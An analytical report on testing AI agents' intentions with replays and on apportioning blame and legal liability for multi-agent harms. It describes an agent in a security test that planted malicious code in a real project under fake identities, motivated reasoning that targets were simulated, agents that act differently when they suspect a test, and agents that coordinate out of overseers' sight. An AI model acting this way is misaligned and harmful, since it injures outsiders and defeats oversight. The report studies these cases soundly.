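Nobody can look up a language model's values in a table like this one, but Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) infer intent from behaviour in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They use a related definition of intent, which concerns policies (the rules that determine what an agent does in each situation it might face), and apply it to trained systems, including language models. An investigator can tell the model that the outcome will happen whatever it does, and observe whether it acts differently.

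### Aims, means, side effects and adopted goals

Guaranteeing an outcome shows whether the agent intended it, but not whether the agent wanted it for its own sake. To find that out, the investigator has to stop the outcome from serving any further goal. For instance, the investigator could tell the orchestrator that an insurer reimburses the company for every refund, so refusing one saves no money. If the orchestrator still refuses valid claims, leaving those customers unpaid was an aim in itself, but if it stops, leaving them unpaid was a means of saving money.

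| Relation to the agent | Example from the refund case | Replay that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lower payouts, for the orchestrator | It stops if payouts will fall anyway |
| Means | Valid claims going unpaid | It stops if the claims will go unpaid anyway, or if refusing them saves nothing |
| Foreseen side effect | Customers losing trust | It carries on even if they will lose trust anyway |
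| Goal adopted from a peer | The letters going out, for C1 | It stops if the orchestrator withdraws the request |

An adopted goal is still a real intention. C1 intends the letters to go out, even if it has no interest in why the orchestrator wants them sent. Adopted goals may be common among current agents. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training models to work under an orchestrator was an important reason its agents deferred to one another in the July 2026 attack.

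An agent can still be to blame for a side effect. If it foresees serious harm and goes ahead, it may deserve as much concern as an agent that wanted the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention for this sort of reason.

### Running the tests

The most direct method is to change one of the agent's beliefs and rerun the episode enough times to account for the model's randomness. The investigator should write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. For example, the investigator could mark the claims in C1's files as invalid in half of the replays. If C1 cares about treating customers fairly, it should send more refusals when the claims are marked invalid. If it wants to cheat customers, it should send fewer, because refusing an invalid claim cheats nobody. If it sends the same number, it is probably indifferent or missed the marking.

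Another test is to remove the benefit, for example by telling the orchestrator that the company has dropped its target for payouts. If the refusals continue at the same rate, either the target wasn't the reason for them or the orchestrator didn't believe what it was told.

The investigator can also offer a harmless route, such as providing enough invalid claims to meet the target without affecting the valid ones. An orchestrator that takes this route was not trying to hurt anyone, though it may have been willing to. The harmless route has to take about as much effort as the harmful one and be about as likely to work, or the choice will mostly reflect those differences.

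Finally, the investigator compares the agent's written reasoning with what it did. A chain of thought that sets out a plan the agent then follows is good evidence of intent. But a chain of thought can omit the real reason or replace it with a more acceptable one, so it is safer to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. For example, if the orchestrator really wanted the ranking to plan telephone staffing, as it wrote, it should not ask for one in replays where the staffing plan is already finished.

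### An attack on a real software project

The most thorough public attempt to test an agent's intent concerns Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

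UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counts 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. Mythos 5 first tried methods within the rules. When those failed, it noticed that a test machine contacted the code-sharing site GitHub, and it concluded that the machine might download malicious code from a project there, which belonged to developers unconnected to the test. The agent submitted malicious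 code under a false identity and emailed the developers. After an outsider warned the developers, it created a second identity to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The bad instructions only partly explain the behavior. According to UK AISI, agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Those runs are only a crude version of the harmless-route test, since an available route can still be very hard, and the agent in the most serious run did try the permitted methods first.

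The instances also used one another's work. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. Anderson adds that instances coordinated through public code repositories across separate runs. The institute had not meant the runs to affect one another.

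In August, UK AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. In the record, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas". If it sincerely believed they were simulated, it made a mistake of fact and did not intend to harm anyone real.

### The replays

In October the institute followed up with a blog post, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The researchers went back to the point in the most serious run where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up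 to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person, that the attack would have real consequences, and that it was out of scope. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

Anthropic ran replays of its own and started them from several different points.

| Replays of Mythos 5 | Attacked without the clarification | Attacked with it |
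|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from early in the run | 83% | 13% |
| Anthropic, from the middle or end of the attack | 98% | 95% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, just before the code was submitted | About 100% | 100% (all 16 clarifications) |

Timing probably explains why the early replays seem to contradict the rest. Before the attack began, a note in the agent's own earlier reasoning that real people might get hurt prevented most attacks. Once the attack was under way, similar information made almost no difference. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's suggestion that a kind of "momentum" builds up. The two teams also edited different kinds of text, but Anthropic's late replays support the same conclusion as the institute's.

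In a further experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues kept all 16 clarifications and added a section headed with an order not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which they found concerning. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The 22 replays in which it stopped are just as informative, because the summary already said that the maintainer was real and out of scope, and the new section mainly added a direct order. Mythos 5 could evidently read and act on the summary, and it responded much more to an order than to facts about harm.

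The researchers also stopped the agent at the same point and questioned it. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked when left to continue the task. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch showed up clearly only in Mythos 5 and two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

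An answer like this shows that the model can work out the harm from the information in its context, which helps establish what the agent could have known. It is much weaker evidence that the agent had the harm in mind while working. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacking replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification. In the most common kind, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude Code in the maintainer's project, although any human programmer who uses Claude Code might have one. In another, it assumed that attacking the project was part of the exercise, then circularly concluded that the project must be too. Every invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer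 was simulated.

As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task, even with all 16 clarifications in place. A separate model, Opus 5, reviewed what the agent had seen in those 25 replays. It judged that the new information counted against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, and favoured a link in only one. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model carry on with its task. They had no access to the training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

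### What Mythos 5 intended

The aim was to obtain the flag. Getting malicious code into the project and deceiving the maintainer were means to that aim. An investigator could test why the deception happened by replaying the run with a maintainer who accepts the code immediately. If the second identity never appears in the replay, Mythos 5 created it in the original run to get the code accepted.

The agent does not seem to have aimed to harm a real person, because an agent with that aim would not have been put off in the early replays. In some runs it foresaw the harm as a side effect, and in others it may not have considered the harm at all. The evidence doesn't support fully excusing the agent for a mistaken belief. Believing that the target is simulated is a weaker excuse if the agent keeps returning to that belief whatever the evidence shows.

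The late replays are harder to interpret because the edited summary's 16 clarifications included a note that nothing in the test network used the project's releases, so the attack could not reach the flag. That note removed the benefit of attacking as well as changing the belief about harm. An agent that accepted the note and was attacking only to get the flag should have stopped, but Mythos 5 carried on. It may have disbelieved the note, which fits the way its answers drifted, or by then it may have been following a plan without reconsidering its purpose. The summary's next steps still included ways to continue the attack, so the note conflicted with the agent's own plan. Replays that changed one clarification at a time, with the plan removed, would help separate these explanations.

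An edit changes what an agent reads, and the investigator can only infer what the agent then believes. A replay tests a new copy of the model in a reconstructed situation, so it can show what the model tends to do there but not what the original instance was thinking. The count of attacks here includes replays where the agent was only preparing to attack. Both the written reasoning and the answers to questions come from the model under investigation.

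### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that suspects a replay isn't real can bias the result in either direction. It may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave well because it thinks someone is testing its ethics, which makes it look safer than it is.

Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for the other four models. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its figure may not apply to a real network.

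Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, although it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the run was for. Newer Claude models attacked rarely or never, and they mentioned a possible test far more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

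Why models refrain from attacking therefore matters as well as how often they do. In the runs where Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. That suggests it would have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

The edits can also make the agent suspect a test, because a tester might add an emphatic note that somebody is a real person. An investigator can check for this by giving some replays an equally emphatic but irrelevant note and comparing how often the agent mentions a test with each note. Excluding every run that shows suspicion works less well, because the agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

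A model's statement that it is in a simulation is not strong evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed this kind of awareness in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation is fake.

### When agents share an intention

The tests so far concern one agent at a time. In *Shared Intention* (1993), the philosopher Michael Bratman sets out what it takes for two people to intend something together, such as painting a house. Each must intend that they paint it, and that they do so because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. All of this must also be common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint the house red all over and the other blue all over, and neither will compromise, they don't share an intention, even though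 each wants the two of them to paint it.

The Mythos 5 instances seem to fall short of this. The agent that offered to collaborate may have intended a joint effort, but a later agent that used its account may have treated the account as a convenient tool. Nothing in the August report shows that the two adjusted their plans to each other, or that the first learned of the second. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face come much closer, because many of them read one another's plans, accepted assignments, and waited when a peer asked them to.

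The investigator can use replay to test Bratman's conditions. One test is to have one agent announce a change of plan and see whether the other adapts its part. Another is to have one agent get stuck and see whether the other helps. Agents that share an intention should adapt and help. An agent that merely exploits another's work should help only where doing so benefits its own task. In the refund case, C1 and C2 had no shared intention if neither knew the other existed, even though they sent the same letters to the same customers.

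### A vote that most members would have opposed

Bratman's shared intention consists of individuals' intentions. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgements and goals and acts on them. Part of their case rests on a problem with voting. Suppose three agents may delete a customer's account only if doing so is both authorised and harmless.

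| | Authorised? | Harmless? | Would delete the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the software takes a vote on each condition and then applies the rule, the group deletes the account. If it asks each agent whether to delete the account, the group keeps it. This can happen without any agent lying or making a logical error. If agents judge independently and each accepts each condition with probability 0.8, this pattern occurs in 6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16, or about 10%, of votes.

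Suppose the deletion does harm. Changing any one of the four "yes" votes would have prevented it, so all three agents have a degree of responsibility of 1. Yet only Agent 1 would have chosen to delete the account. Agent 2 answered a question about authorisation, and presumably would have given the same answer if its vote had made no difference, so it didn't intend the deletion. If it knew how the software would combine the votes, and expected the other two agents to vote as they did, the deletion was at most a side effect it foresaw. An investigator couldn't learn this from the final decision alone, so the joint record needs to include the votes on each condition and the rule for combining the votes.

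List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that, on questions connected in this way, no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual views, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always give a complete and consistent set of group judgements. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold positions that most of its members reject, or give up one of the other conditions.

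A sceptic can reply that talk of group intent merely summarises the members' attitudes. Once we know how the three agents voted and how the software combined the votes, the group's intention explains nothing further. List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes and the way the group is organised determine what the group thinks. They also argue, correctly, that no simple summary of the members' attitudes, such as the majority view on each question, will always tell us what the group thinks. But the example only shows a group making a judgement that most members reject. It doesn't show that the group has a goal of its own, and the rule for combining the votes came from whoever wrote the software.

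An investigator can test whether a harm comes from the organisation or its members by replacing the agents and keeping the organisation. If new agents with ordinary instructions keep causing the same harm under the same rules, the organisation largely explains it, and the group's tendency towards that outcome will predict more than any one agent's motives. If the harm disappears, the sceptic's explanation, that the harm came from individual agents, is enough.

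So far the sceptic seems to have the stronger case about real incidents. Anderson notes two ways to read the Hugging Face attack. Either contact with the group made each agent behave worse, or the group was itself an agent that behaved worse than its members. The first reading already explains the published evidence. OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set up another, which might favour the second reading. That looks like a group pursuing a lasting goal, but copies of one model stuck on the same impossible tasks might have had the same idea twice.

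### One disposition in many copies

When instances share weights, it is unclear how many intentions to count. A tendency to attack outsiders when stuck is a property of the weights, so every copy of Mythos 5 has it. Whether an instance intends a particular outcome also depends on its context, meaning its beliefs, its goals and what it expects its action to do. It therefore makes sense to count dispositions by model and intentions by instance. Instances can share a disposition without having a joint plan, just as a thousand taxpayers can each decide to underreport their income without coordinating.

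Replay measures the disposition, and the investigator has to combine the result with the original record to infer what a particular instance intended.

Incidents can also exaggerate how widespread a disposition is. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, but the runs weren't independent. Some agents used accounts that others had left behind, and UK AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. Anderson distinguishes two ways many copies could go wrong at once. Bad behaviour can spread from agent to agent, or a feature of a shared environment, such as a common code repository, can set off the same behaviour in each agent separately, without any agreement between them.

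To tell agreement from correlation, an investigator can replay the agents separately and then together. Suppose two agents each copy a confidential file in 60% of replays when they run alone. If neither influences the other, both should copy it in 36% of joint replays (0.6 × 0.6). If both copy it in 58% and neither does in 38%, each still copies the file 60% of the time, but they are not acting independently. With 100 joint replays, the standard error on the 58% is about 5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The investigator can then block the agents' messages to see whether the 58% falls to 36%. The replays must all start from the same contexts, because a warning that both agents saw in only some runs would also make them act alike.

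Even if messages between the agents caused the outcome, the second agent may only have been imitating the first. To check, the investigator can have the first agent withdraw after the second has committed. If they had an agreement, the second should object, renegotiate or treat itself as released, while an imitator will probably just withdraw too.

Copies could also coordinate without exchanging messages. An agent that knows the others share its weights might reason that they will reach the same conclusion, and choose a plan that works only if they do. This is more deliberate than correlated behavior, though the agents haven't agreed to anything. The investigator can look for such reasoning in the chain of thought, then replay the episode and tell the agent that the others are running a different company's model. If it abandons the plan, it was probably relying on its copies to reach the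 same conclusion.

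## Decide who must answer for the harm

Suppose the replays in the refund investigation establish that the orchestrator asked for the ranking so that it could refuse customers who wouldn't complain. The orchestrator finished its run weeks ago and has no money, so blaming it won't get anyone a refund. Someone has to compensate the customers, and someone, possibly a different person, has to stop the next orchestrator from doing the same thing.

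### Four meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that the word "responsible" has several meanings. In his example, a ship's captain is responsible for his passengers' safety because that is his job. When he gets drunk and loses the ship, he is responsible for the loss because he caused it, and a court then holds him legally responsible for the passengers' deaths. These meanings all apply to the captain, but in a group of agents they often apply to different parties.

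| Responsibility | Refund case | Use of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: made a difference to the outcome | The orchestrator, Worker A and the senders | Changing the design, or retraining the model if replays show a general tendency |
| Role-based: had the job of preventing it | The manager in charge of refunds | Disciplining the organisation, or moving the job to someone able to do it |
| Moral: could have foreseen it and acted otherwise | Whoever set the payout target without any check on refusals | Deciding how much blame each person deserves |
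| Legal: must pay or face a penalty | The company, and possibly its suppliers | Compensating the customers |

How strong the evidence must be depends on how the finding will be used. A developer who sees a 30% chance that a model tends to cheat customers might sensibly retrain it, since retraining it unnecessarily would do little harm. A civil court usually has to find a claim more likely true than not before it orders anyone to pay.

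The aims of liability policy can conflict. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) distinguishes three: assigning blame to deter harm, letting markets govern the risk, and getting relief to victims quickly. A public fund could pay victims immediately, regardless of fault, but it would not by itself give companies a reason to be careful.

### Blaming an instance that has stopped running

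Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient, so deterrents such as dismissal and liability don't apply to them. People act differently when they fear losing a job, and they remember a penalty afterwards, whereas the next copy of the refund orchestrator will start with the same weights and no memory of the incident.

Telling an agent that it will be held responsible for the result can change its behaviour, as it did for DeepSeek's orchestrator in the delegation experiment. But this effect comes from the warning in the prompt, whether or not anyone penalises the agent.

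Findings about an instance are still evidence about the model. If replays show that most copies would have used the ranking in the same way, the developer has a reason to retrain the model, and only the developer can change that tendency in every copy. The deployer controls other things, including the goal, the permissions, the number of agents and the checks on their work. In the UK AISI incident, the tendency to attack outsiders was in weights that Anthropic had trained, and the institute had supplied the internet access, the disabled filters and the mistaken instructions, so neither party's contribution excuses the other's.

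A tool provider usually knows less. The firm whose email service delivered the refusals could have limited how many emails one account could send, but it couldn't have known which claims were valid. Users vary the most in what they know. An ordinary customer of an AI service knows little about how its agents work, while the GTG-1002 operators knew the whole plan and lied to the agents about it.

One organisation can have several of these roles. Bill text that the Senate Judiciary Committee published in 2025 defines a deployer as anyone, including a developer, who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or others. OpenAI was both developer and deployer under that definition in the attack on Hugging Face.

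Reid and colleagues compare agents to a human team, whose leader answers for what its members do. They want each agent to have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that constrain it. This settles role-based responsibility before anything goes wrong, but not moral responsibility, because a company could give the role to a manager who has no power to change the agent's permissions.

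### Many hands, gaps and voids

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. He argued for judging each official personally, by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected the two usual answers. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known or controlled, and blaming the whole organisation treats the official who objected like the one who wrote the policy. An investigator can easily make the same mistakes with AI agents, by blaming only whoever owns the orchestrator or by blaming everyone involved equally.

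Thompson's officials are responsible but hard to identify. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there may be no responsible person to identify. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they control what it does. Matthias thought they lose this control over machines that learn, because nobody can predict how such a machine will behave after learning from experience. If responsibility requires control, no one will be responsible for some of the machine's actions. Society must then either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

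Such gaps can arise without a learning machine. *Responsibility Voids* (2011), by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, shows that a committee can reach a decision for which no member is individually responsible. A member may have cast a vote that made no difference, had no acceptable alternative, or not known what the vote would lead to. If separate companies had supplied C1 and C2, each could argue that the refusals would have gone out without its agent.

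In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), Braham and van Hees offer a way to answer this excuse by considering whether a person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, which is easier than preventing it. C1's supplier could have stopped its agent from sending the letters. C2 would still have sent them, but C1's supplier would have had no part in the harm. On this view, redundancy excuses neither company.

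### The reply that somebody chose the design

The usual reply to Matthias is that somebody chose the design and the permissions, and chose to leave out checks. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at every step, while in Kant's philosophy it describes a being that can give itself moral law and so bear moral responsibility. An engineer who attributes a failure to "autonomous behaviour" can therefore seem to be saying that the system is to blame. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, Medsker and Virmani look for the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

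Choosing a permission is different from foreseeing what an agent will do with it, as Matthias could answer, but people can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing its details. The owner of a dog that has bitten someone is responsible for the next bite, even without predicting the victim. OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted that its agents would build a message board out of file names. But it knew it had given tens of thousands of persistent agents reduced safeguards, and some of its staff had seen agents using a board weeks before the attack.

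That looks much more like a problem of many hands than a responsibility gap, since several people had part of the warning and nobody combined the parts. A responsibility gap would require that no careful developer or deployer had reason to expect harm of that general kind. After the incidents of 2026, few developers or deployers could plausibly claim they had no reason to expect it.

### Scoring blameworthiness

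Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition of intention the previous section used, also define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. It measures how far a party believed it could have lowered the chance of harm, discounted by the cost of doing so. If the party chose action *a* when it could have chosen *b*, the score is

(chance of harm with *a* − chance of harm with *b*) × (*N* − extra cost of *b*) / *N*

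The first bracket counts as 0 if *b* would not have lowered the risk, and the extra cost counts as 0 if *b* was no more expensive. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and raising *N* makes cost matter less. If there were several alternatives, the party gets the highest score that any of them produces.

Suppose the refund company believed its agents had a 20% chance of cheating customers, and that having a person review a sample of refusals would cut the risk to 2%. If the check cost almost nothing, the company scores 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. A user who believed the risk was 1%, and could have declined to use the system without losing anything, scores 0.01.

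| Party | Believed risk | Risk with the alternative | Cost of the alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 20% | 2% | Negligible | 0.18 |
| Deployer with an expensive check | 20% | 2% | Half of *N* | 0.09 |
| User | 1% | 0% | None | 0.01 |
| User who knew of the 20% risk | 20% | 0% | None | 0.20 |

A user who knew of the higher risk gets a slightly higher score than the deployer, because declining removes the risk entirely. The example of the expensive check shows how much the scores depend on *N*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective, so an investigator should set it before calculating anyone's score.

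A party could try to get a low score by believing that nothing will go wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the investigator use the beliefs the party ought to have had. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it can kill patients with a heart condition. For a deployer, the equivalent warnings would include published incident reports and its own logs.

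The score applies to one outcome at a time. A review that catches wrongly refused claims does nothing to prevent a leak of customers' addresses, so failing to run it adds no blame for a leak. The score also leaves out intention. Under this definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people and kills one is fully blameworthy for that death, even though they were trying to save lives. The scores can't be read as shares of the compensation, because each is based on a different party's beliefs, so scores of 0.18 and 0.01 don't mean that the deployer owes about 95%.

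### Blame for what a group could have prevented

The definition gives odd results when many parties can each say that their own choice made no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly believes that ten others will overfish anyway, and overfishes too. Each fisherman's score is close to 0, although together they destroyed the fishery.

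Friedenberg and Halpern score the group's blame first. They compare the actual chance of harm with the chance if members had coordinated, then reduce the difference according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. For example, if a group of fishermen overfish but no two speak the same language, coordination is almost impossible and the group's score is near 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, the score is high, even if none of them wanted such an agreement.

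They divide the group's score among its members using the Shapley value, the method used earlier in this report for causal shares. It is the only method that meets three conditions. The members' scores must add up to the group's score. Renaming the members must not change their scores. If a member contributes at least as much to every subgroup's score in one situation as in another, that member must not receive less blame in the first situation.

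Suppose different companies run C1 and C2. Each believes there is a 20% chance that valid claims will go unpaid, and that checking its own letters would achieve nothing because the other agent would send them anyway, so each scores 0 on its own. If both companies checked, the risk would fall to 2%, and arranging this would cost a tenth of *N*. The group's score is therefore (0.20 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.162, and each company's share is half of that, 0.081.

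Even a group member who acted well can receive some blame. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine a committee of seven that fails to pass a good bill because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the other members had a 60% chance of voting yes and that social pressure could raise that chance. Her blame score is 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still scores 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. A company whose agent behaved properly might similarly deserve a little blame if it foresaw the harm and told nobody.

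Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination and has no fixed share for each ingredient. The comparison seems apt for harms with diffuse causes, where an investigator can leave moral blame undivided. Compensation still has to be divided, because each company has to know what it owes. Choosing whose beliefs to use is a harder problem for the method, since a group has no obvious beliefs of its own. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either one member's beliefs or those that society considers reasonable. Society's standard seems better for companies, because it doesn't reward the company that looked least closely.

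### The law in Europe

Liability doesn't always depend on blame. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

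When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. The company that pays can then seek to recover money from the others under national law. It can't use a third party's contribution to the damage to reduce what it owes the victim, or use a contract to escape that liability.

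Several other rules suit harms that arise between agents. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. A company that sells a ranking agent for use with other firms' orchestrators therefore can't insist that the court judge the agent in isolation. If a company doesn't disclose relevant evidence when required to, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

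But a company escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, so Matthias's gap can still arise.

The directive also wouldn't cover most of the harms in this report. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't claim. The refund customers are individuals, but they lost only money. Many of the agents in the July attack were instances of an internal model in a test, and a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. These victims would have to rely on other national law.

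A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law. Recent incidents have intensified the debate, including over who should answer for harm that occurs during testing.

### American proposals and the Australian report

The United States has no federal law specifically about who pays when AI agents cause harm, but state law partly addresses the question. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This puts the reply to Matthias into law, but it doesn't determine which of several companies should pay.

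The most ambitious federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

A rule like this would fit the Hugging Face attack well, since OpenAI never meant its agents to break into another company. The refund case is harder because the model's developer didn't intend the refusals but the deployer had asked for lower payouts, so the answer depends on whose intentions count. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the human operators wanted the agents to do what they did, so a rule about unintended actions might not apply to the developer.

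The CLAIM Act, drafted by Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies, which suggests liability for carelessness. If the draft became law in that form, it could displace protections such as California's.

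Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill filed in February, would instead shield developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. Such harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). As applied to the deployer example, a developer that had published both documents but carelessly skipped a cheap check would owe nothing for such harms, even if the check would have greatly reduced the risk.

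Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that making developers liable after the fact is inadequate on its own for the most advanced AI, and in some respects perverse, because society relies on those developers to discover the risks. A developer that expects to pay for dangers it knew about may prefer not to look for them. Judging it by what it should have known reduces this incentive but probably doesn't remove it, since outsiders may not know what a proper search would have found.

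The August 2026 report that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government is useful mainly for explaining when responsibility becomes hard to assign. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to any. The report separates systems into three categories. When one organisation governs the system, it can name a responsible party for every agent. When several organisations accept shared rules, as in an online marketplace, they can settle responsibility in their agreement. In an open environment with no central authority, there may be no agreement to consult. A company can leave the first category without noticing, for example when a customer sends their own AI agent to argue about a refund.

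### When the agents belong to different companies

Existing legal doctrines fit such mixtures badly. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan explains that the law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but an orchestrator may choose other companies' agents while running. An employer's liability for its staff likewise assumes that someone authorised them to act. Srinivasan suggests three possible rules: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible.

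In cases like the refund one, the orchestrator's developer seems to be the wrong party to presume responsible. The company that runs the orchestrator sets its goal and can read its assignments, while the developer may not know about the payout target. The comparison below therefore applies the presumption to the company that runs it.

Suppose one company runs the refund orchestrator, a second supplies Worker A, and a third supplies both senders. The customers lose $120,000. A court finds the orchestrator's company 75% at fault and the senders' company 25%, and clears Worker A's supplier. The table shows how much the customers recover.

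| Rule | All companies can pay | Senders' company is bankrupt | Orchestrator's company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Whoever runs the orchestrator pays | $120,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Each pays in proportion to fault | $120,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |

Joint liability protects the customers best, but it can be hard on a company with a small part in the harm. If the orchestrator's company goes bankrupt, the senders' company pays the full $120,000 even though it bears a quarter of the fault. The rule applies only to companies that are liable, so it doesn't help the customers when each agent acted reasonably on its own and a court finds nobody at fault.

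Making the orchestrator's company pay is simpler, and it gives the party with the best view of the whole task a reason to watch it. But a company could put its orchestrator in a subsidiary with no assets. The rule also assumes that somebody appointed the orchestrator. In the July attack, an agent took on that role by itself, and other agents led the break-in. If those agents had belonged to different companies, whichever company owned the coordinator would have had to pay for the whole attack.

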